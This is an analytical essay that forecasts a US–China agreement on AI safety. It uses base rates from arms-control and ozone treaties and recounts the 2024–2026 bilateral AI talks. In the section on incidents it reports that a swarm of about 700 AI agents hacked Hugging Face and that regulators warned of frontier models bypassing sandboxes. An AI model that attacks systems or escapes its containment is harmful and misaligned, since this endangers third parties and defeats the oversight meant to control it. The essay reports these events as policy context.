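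The diplomacy has also happened in a different order from the one in Guest's calculation. He expected the US to settle a position with its allies before approaching China, but in 2026 the US opened talks with China directly, and several of its allies signed the Paris declaration without it. Researchers are still proposing agreements like CHARTS. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty with a compute threshold, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want a coalition led by the US and China to restrict the scale of training. These proposals are weak evidence that the US or Chinese government wants such an agreement.

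### Where multiplying stages goes wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks forecasters should avoid this method. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* illustrates his objection with an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying those six chances, at 50% each, gives 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 75%.

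A low forecast in 2015 may still have been reasonable. The estimates for the later stages were more likely to be wrong, because a candidate who has won the early contests is stronger than he seemed beforehand. It would be easy to make the same mistake with CHARTS, for example by multiplying Guest's 42% by the workshop's 7% for chip-tracking firmware. Two governments frightened enough to negotiate seriously would be much more willing to require such firmware than the 7% implies.

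People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Somebody who thinks a stage is almost certain may write 85% rather than 98%. Over six stages, that gives a combined probability of 38% instead of 89%. Simply adding stages can therefore lower an estimate.

Some evidence suggests that the method works anyway. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) found few studies that tested it on human forecasters, so he tested GPT-4 on 100 Metaculus questions that resolved after its training. GPT-4 estimated each probability once directly and once by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. He expected the stages to do worse, but the average log score improved from −0.439 to −0.206. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a perfect score is zero. If he used natural logarithms, the typical probability on the right answer rose from about 64% to 81%.

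Part of that gain may not come from the stages. The direct prompt told the model to give only a number, while the staged prompt let it write out its reasoning first. If most of the questions resolved to no, as often happens on forecasting sites, a method could also score well just by lowering probabilities. niplav suspected that the benefit came from clearer thinking, and suggested comparing the stages with a plain instruction to think step by step.

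Guest was careful to make his second probability conditional on his first, so he avoided Silver's mistake. The greater problem in his calculation is a missing route. He thought it 50% likely that settling a position with allies first was the most workable approach and 30% likely that direct US–China talks were, but he calculated a probability only for the first. If the allies failed to agree, Washington might still negotiate with Beijing alone. Suppose the chance of that was 25%. The total would then rise from 42% to

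$$0.42 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 52\%$$

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how adding routes can make an outcome seem too likely. Ten routes to an agreement with a 5% chance each seem to add up to 50%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, because more than one can succeed. If all ten require good relations between Washington and Beijing, and the chance of good relations is only 15%, the total can't exceed 15%.

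Accounting for the link between stages would probably lower the result of the Bristol calculation. Multiplying 60% by 74.5% treats the arrival of awareness and of transformative AI as unrelated, but rapid progress would bring both forward. Guest similarly argued in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* that AI capable enough to alarm governments may not be far from AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

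For an invented example, suppose there is a 40% chance that AI is advancing fast. In that case elites have a 90% chance of becoming alarmed by the end of 2026, and transformative AI has only a 40% chance of arriving late enough for CHARTS. If AI is advancing slowly, the figures are 40% and 97.5%. The averages are still 60% and 74.5%, but the chance of both together is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.975 \approx 38\%$$

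instead of 45%. In this example, governments that become alarmed early have too little time in about 37% of cases, compared with 25.5% if the two were unrelated, because early alarm is more common when AI is advancing fast.

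## How long earlier agreements took

Guest based his estimate of four years of negotiation partly on how long earlier agreements took. Treaty dates are public, so this base rate is easier to check than a judgement about stages. It still depends on which agreements are included and what counts as the start of each one, and either choice can change the forecast by years.

### Six agreements and their dates

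The list below includes two nuclear agreements: the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not put to military use, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions (BWC and CWC) each ban a whole class of weapon. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The last agreement is the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention.

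| Agreement | First serious proposal | Talks begin | Opens for signature | In force | Checks begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute | Dec 1953 | Mar 1954 | Oct 1956 | Jul 1957 | 1962 |
| NPT | Oct 1958 | Aug 1965 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | 1972 |
| BWC | Aug 1968 | Jul 1969 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | never |
| CWC | Apr 1972 | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | Jun 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol | Apr 1983 | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 1989, by self-reporting |
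| AI convention | Dec 2020 | Apr 2022 | Sep 2024 | not by Sep 2026 | not yet |

The first two columns involve judgement, though nobody disputes the signature dates. For the NPT, the first proposal is the draft resolution that Ireland presented at the UN on 17 October 1958. Until then, governments had discussed the spread of nuclear weapons only as part of general disarmament debates, according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия, 1968 год* (2012). The negotiations ran from 1965 to 1968 in a committee of eighteen nations, according to the Wilson Center's *Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The count for the CWC starts when the BWC opened for signature, because the BWC obliged its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons.

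The other four intervals start from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, a British paper that suggested banning biological weapons separately, a Nordic proposal to limit ozone-destroying gases, and a Council of Europe feasibility study. The intervals below are in years.

| Agreement | Talks to signature | Proposal to signature | Proposal to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 0.8 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
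| AI convention | 2.4 | 3.7 | more than 5.7 |
| IAEA statute | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| BWC | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| NPT | 2.9 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| CWC | 12.8 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| **Median** | **2.7** | **4.1** | **6 to 9** |

The last median is a range because the AI convention has not yet come into force. The median would be about 6 years if the convention came into force tomorrow, and 9 years if it never does.

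Even for a single agreement, the time taken depends on where the count starts. The Montreal Protocol took nine months from the first meeting about its text, 5.7 years from the start of broader ozone talks in January 1982, and 13 years from 1974, when two chemists first warned of the danger. For the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years of negotiations. In FCDO (2022), a guest post for the UK's foreign ministry, a British participant counts "some twenty years". Both are right, because the first count starts in 1980 and the second in 1972.

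### From intervals to dates

The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed date from 2023 onwards, so mid-2023 is a reasonable date to start counting from for AI. The start of talks is harder to date, because American and Chinese officials first met on AI in May 2024 but announced a fuller dialogue in September 2026.

| Clock | Fastest case | Median | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
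| Signature, from proposals in mid-2023 | spring 2026 | summer 2027 | 2044 |
| Signature, from talks in May 2024 | early 2025 | early 2027 | 2037 |
| Signature, from talks in September 2026 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 | 2039 |
| In force, from proposals in mid-2023 | early 2027 | 2029–2032 | 2048 |

Two of the dates have already passed, so a forecaster in December 2026 should drop the cases that AI can no longer match. In the first row, this removes only the IAEA. The median of the remaining five cases is 4.4 years, which gives a forecast of late 2027.

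That is hard to believe, because Washington and Beijing have no draft text and are not negotiating a limit or a test. They only plan to talk about incidents and exchange testing practice. The periods measured in the second and third rows arguably haven't begun. If the two governments began negotiating a treaty text at the start of 2028 and took the median time, they would sign it in the autumn of 2030.

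### The talks that ended in nothing

The bigger problem with these dates is that the list includes only agreements that were signed. Estimating the length of a job search by asking only people with jobs has the same problem, because it leaves out everyone still looking.

States have not yet agreed limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Campaigners have demanded limits since 2013, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed them since 2014. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties agreed to spend two more years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", according to The Standard's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*. They will decide later whether it should be a treaty. Rain Liivoja, a director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, told the paper that there would probably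 be no treaty by the end of 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026 (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), which was at least two years too early.

In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, so lack of support wasn't the problem. Around 100 wanted binding rules soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate on states that exploited the convention's consensus rule, which lets a single country block a decision. A majority could get round that rule by negotiating elsewhere and signing without the military powers. That wouldn't help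 with a US–China standard, because either government can prevent agreement by refusing, whatever the voting rule.

Two older efforts have gone even longer without agreement. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for bombs, and governments still haven't concluded one. In September 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set out to add the verification measures it lacks. Those talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

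Adding these three cases to the six raises the median time from proposal to signature from 4.1 years to 9.7, which moves the projected date for an AI agreement from summer 2027 to early 2033. Two more failures would raise the median to 20.8 years, and with a sixth failure, half the cases would have no signature date. The base rate therefore depends on how many failed proposals the forecaster remembers, and forecasters presumably forget more failures than treaties.

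Including the three failures raises the median time from the start of talks to agreement only slightly, from 2.7 years to 2.9, because five of the six successful negotiations took less than three years. Most of the long waits came before governments seriously negotiated, or in talks that never produced an agreement.

A yearly hazard handles unfinished cases better than a median does, because each of them contributes the years it has waited so far. The six successes waited 45.2 years in total between proposal and signature, and the three failures have waited another 78.8 up to December 2026. The hazard with and without the failures is

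$$\frac{6}{45.2} \approx 13\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{6}{45.2+78.8} \approx 4.8\%$$

a year. The lower figure gives about a 14% chance of a signature before 2030 and 32% before 2035. Metaculus forecasters gave 26% and 40% in October 2025 for a treaty signed by the US and China, so the base rate supports the view that their ladder was too high, at least for the earlier deadline.

Even the 4.8% hazard should be lowered somewhat, because it counts agreements regardless of which states signed them. The CWC is the only one of the six that both the US and China signed within its first year, and it also took the longest. There is only one such case partly because, for most of the period, the rival power that mattered was the Soviet Union. Washington and Moscow both signed promptly in five of the six cases, and counting only those five lowers the hazard to about 4%.

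The exception is the AI convention, which China has not signed and which has stalled since signature. It had 21 signatories by June 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* listed only one ratification on 1 September, by the European Union. The convention needs five to enter into force, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two reasons for the delay. Ratification takes parliamentary votes, legal reviews and sometimes new domestic law. Governments also get good publicity as soon as they sign, whereas once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will start to interpret it and monitor compliance. If governments hesitate to ratify a treaty this flexible,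 they will probably take longer to ratify one with inspectors.

### Why the Montreal Protocol was quick

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. After years of talks about the ozone layer, governments signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, but it still set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Negotiations on limits opened in December 1986 and ended in September 1987 with the protocol, in which governments agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s.

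Few companies made CFCs, and the largest producer, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. From then on, it had less to lose from a treaty, and something to gain from one that also bound its foreign competitors. Consumption was also concentrated. The protocol could come into force once its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so the negotiators didn't have to wait for every country to join.

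The ozone hole probably influenced the agreement less directly than people often assume. It alarmed the public and made delay look dangerous, but scientists had not yet settled its cause when governments signed, and the case for limits still rested on chemical research from the 1970s.

Verification relied on governments reporting their own production and trade figures, and nobody inspected factories. Cheating would have been fairly easy to notice, because the product was a bulk chemical with a handful of makers, and it would have brought little military advantage.

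The protocol also has an unusual rule that lets its parties tighten existing cuts by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them without a new round of ratification. The negotiators could therefore sign a modest first cut and leave the argument about a complete ban for later.

### Why chemical weapons took twenty years

Until the late 1960s, governments usually discussed biological and chemical weapons together. They then dealt with the two separately (OPCW, 2020). The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 with no verification system. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which included inspections, took two decades longer.

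Inspection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The US had given up biological weapons in 1969, while both superpowers held large chemical stockpiles and thought they might need them. By the 1970s and 1980s, about 25 states were developing chemical weapons capabilities, according to UNODA. But negotiators argued most about inspection. Many ordinary factories handle ingredients for chemical weapons, so convincing inspections have to cover private industry as well as army depots. Each government wants to see everything in the other's plants while protecting its own military and commercial secrets.

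A US–Soviet working group discussed the main elements of what became the Chemical Weapons Convention in the late 1970s, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority for the convention. These included control of the ingredients, a secretariat, routine inspections, and challenge inspections, in which one state demands access to a suspected site in another. Agreeing on how intrusive the inspections should be took another decade or more. In November 1983, fifty diplomats from thirty countries attended a workshop on verification at Tooele in Utah, but the Soviet Union and all its allies except Romania declined to take part. In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty with systematic on-site inspection. The Soviet Union dismissed it at once, but according to the Federation of American Scientists it became the basis of the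 negotiations.

Events outside the negotiations helped move the Chemical Weapons Convention forward. Iraq's use of chemical weapons in its war with Iran made the talks more urgent towards the end of the 1980s (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*). In 1987 Moscow, under Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted mandatory challenge inspections, but the details still took five more years. In June 1992, less than three months before the text was final, the chairman's note to delegates still included challenge inspections and verification in the chemical industry among the major issues (Conference on Disarmament, *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1992).

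After the CWC was signed, a preparatory commission spent four years finishing the rules and building the inspectorate. The Bristol report allowed too little time for this step, a year at most. The gap between signature and the first checks was 4.4 years for the CWC, more than five for the IAEA, and about three and a half for the NPT, which could use the IAEA's existing inspectors. Using 4.4 years in the simple version of the Bristol calculation lowers the chance of having enough time from 45% to about 40%.

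### Is AI more like CFCs or chemical weapons?

The best argument that states could agree quickly is that frontier AI depends on very few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. Regulators would need to watch perhaps five to ten very large companies, whose data centres are expensive and hard to hide.

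Belfield would use this concentration as an incentive. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose AI regulation met the standards of a new international agency could import the most advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. But the US and its allies would hold most of the leverage. China might accept inspection in return for chips, or it might rely on its own chips, and then the incentive would fail with the country that matters most. Belfield expects the full set of institutions to take "years or decades", and says his scenarios become much less appealing if developers learn to train frontier models with less hardware or across scattered sites.

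AI also lacks a substitute. Companies that stopped selling CFCs could sell other refrigerants, but a company that stops training more capable models has no safer product that gives its customers, or its country's armed forces, the same advantage. Autonomous weapons are the closer precedent for AI's military value, and the states that have that technology have resisted binding rules on it for more than a decade.

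A fixed threshold would also become outdated while governments negotiated the treaty. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after a negotiation of median length, 2.7 years, a model trained at the agreed limit would be as capable as one that needed 19 times as much computation when the talks began. After a negotiation as long as the CWC's, the factor would be over a million. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who want governments to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. One draft treaty in the same review has its parties meet at least once a year to revise them. Amendments that each country must ratify are too slow for either schedule, so the Montreal rule on adjustments may be the most useful thing AI negotiators could borrow.

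A treaty based on a specific safety test rather than a threshold would be delayed for a different reason. The same review quotes the British institute's view that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Governments could still agree to run the same test, but they might be reluctant to make a model's release depend on the result.

AI looks most like chemical weapons when it comes to verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². States would use intelligence agencies, supply-chain records and data on power consumption to find existing chips, then track new chips and monitor how their owners use them. The agreement would also restrict some research,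 and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Research is much harder to observe than chips, which inspectors can count, and a government that opened its laboratories to foreign interviewers would be taking a risk similar to one the CWC's negotiators had to consider.

The draft's upper limit on training computation is roughly a quarter of what was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Adopting it would forbid both countries' companies from repeating training runs they have already done, whereas the Montreal Protocol's first step gave producers years to cut back. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the less concentrated supply chains will become. If so, delay makes verification harder, which causes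 further delay. The chemical talks had a milder version of this problem, since the number of plants to inspect grew slowly.

Some design choices would shorten the talks. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of only the US and China, partly because a small group can change the rules quickly. They also describe a staged version that builds up to the full agreement. The question of when the limits would end could by itself delay signature. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, among others, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty, so negotiators have no ready model. He recommends fixing a period in advance and having a new organisation use that time to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw in extraordinary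 circumstances with four months' notice. Like the Vienna convention on ozone, this would let governments sign before they had settled the hardest point. The risk is that companies that expect the limits to lapse will prepare to expand as the deadline approaches.

The likely date therefore depends on how much checking the agreement requires. If the United States and China started negotiating a shared test in mid-2027 and left out inspection, as the BWC did, a typical negotiation would end in about 2030. If they insisted on access to each other's data centres and took as long as the CWC, they would finish in about 2040. An inspectorate that already existed could shorten the second negotiation considerably, as the IAEA probably did for the NPT, but nobody has founded one for AI.

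## US–China talks from 2024 to November 2026: what sped them up and what held them back

By early December 2026, the United States and China had not started either kind of negotiation. The table shows where the results of their talks since May 2024 fall on the scale from official talks (step 1) to a treaty in force with verification (step 7).

| Meeting | Result | Form | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
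| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Exchange of views on AI risk | Separate national accounts | Step 1 |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same point in both national accounts | Close to step 2, but about weapons |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Plan for a new AI dialogue | Chinese confirmation four days later | Promise of step 1 |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Dialogue set up, alert system proposed | Remarks by the US Treasury Secretary | Step 1 |
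| Washington, 24 September 2026 | Dialogue confirmed, incident channel agreed | Two national texts | Promise of step 3 |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, "joint guardrails" | Spoken remarks by American leaders | Below step 2 |

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The Geneva talks followed a promise President Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2023. Officials explained how their governments approached AI risk but issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither government reported the other's complaint, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

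In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, so it is the closest the two countries have come to a joint declaration on AI risk. But the affirmation does not cover testing or limiting frontier models, and neither government explained how the other could verify its compliance.

It is less clear what Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026. On the last day of the visit, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported, citing its own sources, that the two governments had agreed to set up shared guardrails for advanced models. Trump told reporters on Air Force One that guardrails had been on the agenda, along with sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The Next Web took this as more of a procedural signal than a policy announcement. According to CSIS's *What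 the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's readout explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

China's foreign ministry then confirmed a dialogue, but the leaders had discussed the idea in May without formalising it, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details by July.

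KJZZ described Trump's November announcement of "joint guardrails" as a new move, but MLex's sources had said in May that the leaders had agreed on guardrails. If the sources were right, the leaders had agreed twice by November and published nothing either time. If they were wrong, anyone who relied on them in May counted an agreement at least six months too early. Either way, a report that leaders have "agreed guardrails" should only slightly raise the forecast probability of a shared test.

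### New York and Washington

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic policy, in New York. Lim and Kok report that afterwards Bessent declared the dialogue established and said its next meeting might be in two months. He also said the US had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Despite that headline, only the US had made the proposal, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

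Beijing accepted the idea within a week. Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and late the next day the administration published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing the dialogue and a channel for incidents. China published its own version on 26 September. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* uses "AI" throughout and calls the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the two governments published different names for it.

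Both texts leave out more important things. The White House didn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what each government would tell the other. In China's account, Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). But in the passages on the dialogue, the governments promised only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits.

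The two governments agreed in principle to the AI notification channel five days after it was proposed, but putting it into operation was slower. The headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, suggests that the design was still an American proposal on 3 October. On 16 November, more than seven weeks after the agreement, the system was still not operational and the governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

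### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). That passage does not mention guardrails or weapons. Bessent and Trump made the two more specific claims, about military decisions and joint guardrails, the next day.

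Describing the military understanding in an interview, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that "no major military operation" should start without a human, The Straits Times reported. Under the second version, an AI system could still decide on a small strike by itself. TechRadar notes that the governments have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

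The Shenzhen understanding extends the Lima statement's scope from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, but the commitment is vaguer and takes a weaker form. Both governments put their position in writing in 2024, whereas only an American official described the 2026 understanding, in a television interview.

### The exchange on testing, and what was scheduled next

It remains unclear whether the two governments held their planned exchange on testing models before release. In a speech on 10 November, nine days before the summit, Bessent said that they had "agreed" to establish the incident channel but that he "expected" the exchange on testing, so the exchange was the less certain of the two. The Straits Times' report of his interview after the summit doesn't mention the exchange, and KJZZ describes the results of the whole trip as mostly agreements to keep talking. Officials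 may have compared testing methods in private, but the speech isn't enough evidence for a forecaster to treat step 4 as achieved.

The dialogue's own November meeting is also hard to confirm. The Korea Times interpreted the September promise of another exchange as a reference to the Trump–Xi meeting. If that is correct, the governments kept their promise. If they meant a separate session between officials, there is no clear evidence that it took place.

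Experts had modest hopes for November. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped for a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chan considered both feasible, but the reports from Shenzhen describe neither.

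The next Trump–Xi summit, their fourth of the year, was expected in December at the G20 meeting in Miami. A G20 text on AI safety seems unlikely, because Washington had asked the group not to govern AI, as Stan reported in September. Any result in Miami would more probably come from the two leaders' own meeting.

### Which explanations fit the record

A suggested cause has good support if it came before the step it is meant to explain and an official gave it as a reason. If only commentators connect the two, the support is weak. The last column covers official statements about these meetings.

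| Suggested cause | Timing | Did officials cite it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meetings (faster) | Fits every result in 2026 | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack (faster) | Too late for the dialogue, fits the channel | Only indirectly |
| Company calls to slow down (faster) | Too late for the dialogue, fits the channel | No |
| Fear of losing the lead (slower) | Fits | Yes, Trump did |
| Chip controls (slower) | The leaders met despite new rules | Only as a grievance |
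| Accusations of copying (slower) | Talks went ahead | Only as a grievance |
| Opposition to a slowdown (slower) | Fits the lack of any limit | Yes, in general terms |
| Different regulation (slower) | Not yet testable | No |

### Leaders' meetings

Every result in 2026 came within a week of a meeting between Trump and Xi, though those weeks make up only about a seventh of the period from January to November. Officials also credited the meetings, and Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the new dialogue. Chan thinks Chinese officials need a "green light from the top" before they can engage seriously on AI.

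The coincidence arises partly because governments save announcements for summits, so a summit can determine when a result appears without causing it. Leaders can also meet without reaching a deal on AI safety, as Trump and Xi did in South Korea in October 2025, when they agreed a trade truce. The months after each 2026 summit suggest that a leader's promise doesn't by itself get officials to carry it out. The dialogue promised in May didn't begin until September, and the incident channel still wasn't in place in mid-November.

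The number of summits therefore matters for a forecast. If each Trump–Xi meeting had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of producing a named safety test, a year with four meetings would have about an 8% chance and a year with one would have 2%. The yearly chance could fall by three-quarters because the leaders were busy elsewhere, even if relations were no worse.

### Incidents and company appeals

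The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk in May 2026, a month after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented cyberattack capabilities. Chow reports that Mythos raised high-level concern about AI risks in both countries, and the timing suggests that this helped start the dialogue. In July a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but this happened too late to have prompted the agreement.

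The attack is a more plausible cause of the incident channel, which Washington proposed about two months later. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Bessent had included uncontrollable agents and non-state actors among the dangers the two sides needed to discuss. On 1 September China's cyberspace regulator called for vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. So both governments were worried about the kind of failure that had happened in July. But in Zhao's account, neither Bessent nor the regulator mentioned the attack when raising these dangers, and rival powers commonly propose such hotlines before a summit.

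The attack did not affect the date of the Washington summit. The White House had already announced in May, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), that Xi would visit in the autumn. The attack may have affected what the leaders discussed when they met in September.

The same applies to the appeals from companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September calling for developers to "pace the frontier", eight days before Bessent and He met in New York. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* begins by noting that the agreement came after weeks of growing calls for regulation, which does not show that the calls had any effect. Amodei wanted to slow development when safeguards fell behind, while the governments agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents. If his essay had persuaded them, the agreement would probably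 have mentioned pacing.

The essay may have made agreement harder. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the US and the world, and he combined his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its effect on competition as well as its safety benefits.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to a shared standard. Developers would agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the proposal, according to Fauchet (2026) in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*. If American and Chinese companies both adopted such limits, governments would have a draft to work from. So far the proposal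 concerns companies, and none of the summits' official statements mentions it. Fauchet doubts that it could work without governments, because a company with a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind.

Domestic politics may also explain why Trump, who was reluctant to add guardrails in September, announced some in November. Between those dates, technology outages in the US led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties showed in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data-centre growth. KJZZ reports these events alongside the announcement but doesn't quote Trump giving them as reasons, so this explanation too is based on timing.

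### The fear of losing the lead

The best-documented obstacle is the American fear of falling behind, because Trump stated it himself. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times. Bessent argued similarly in November that the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

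China's government, for its part, worries about being kept in second place. Lim and Kok report that it has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told them that Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

The US and China moved closer to cooperation as Chinese models caught up, which suggests that fear of losing the lead wasn't the only influence on the talks. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models' benchmark scores were 15% below those of their American rivals early in 2026, 9% below in May and about 3% below by early October. In the same months, the two governments went from having no dialogue to agreeing on an incident channel. A narrower gap may make each government more afraid to pause but also readier to talk, since both countries now have systems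 that could cause a serious accident. Three observations can't settle the matter, and benchmark scores are a poor measure of national power, since Bessent still thought China was "many years behind" in chips.

Washington also objects to international governance itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At APEC, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, and the next day he announced joint guardrails with Xi. These positions are compatible if he objects to rules written by many countries but not to a deal between two leaders. This makes a short bilateral text more likely than American membership of a broad treaty.

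### Chips and accusations of copying

The talks continued despite three hostile American moves before the autumn meetings. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless, but He Lifeng still met Bessent in New York twelve days later.

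The other two moves came in the week of the Shenzhen summit. On 15 November the State Department announced that the US and nine partners had signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, which includes a promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers could rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Three days later Xi met Trump as planned and called for more coordination on AI safety.

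These disputes did not stop the meetings, but they may have reduced what the leaders could agree on. We can't know what the leaders would have agreed on in November if relations had been friendlier. Officials may also time or soften hostile measures to avoid wrecking a summit.

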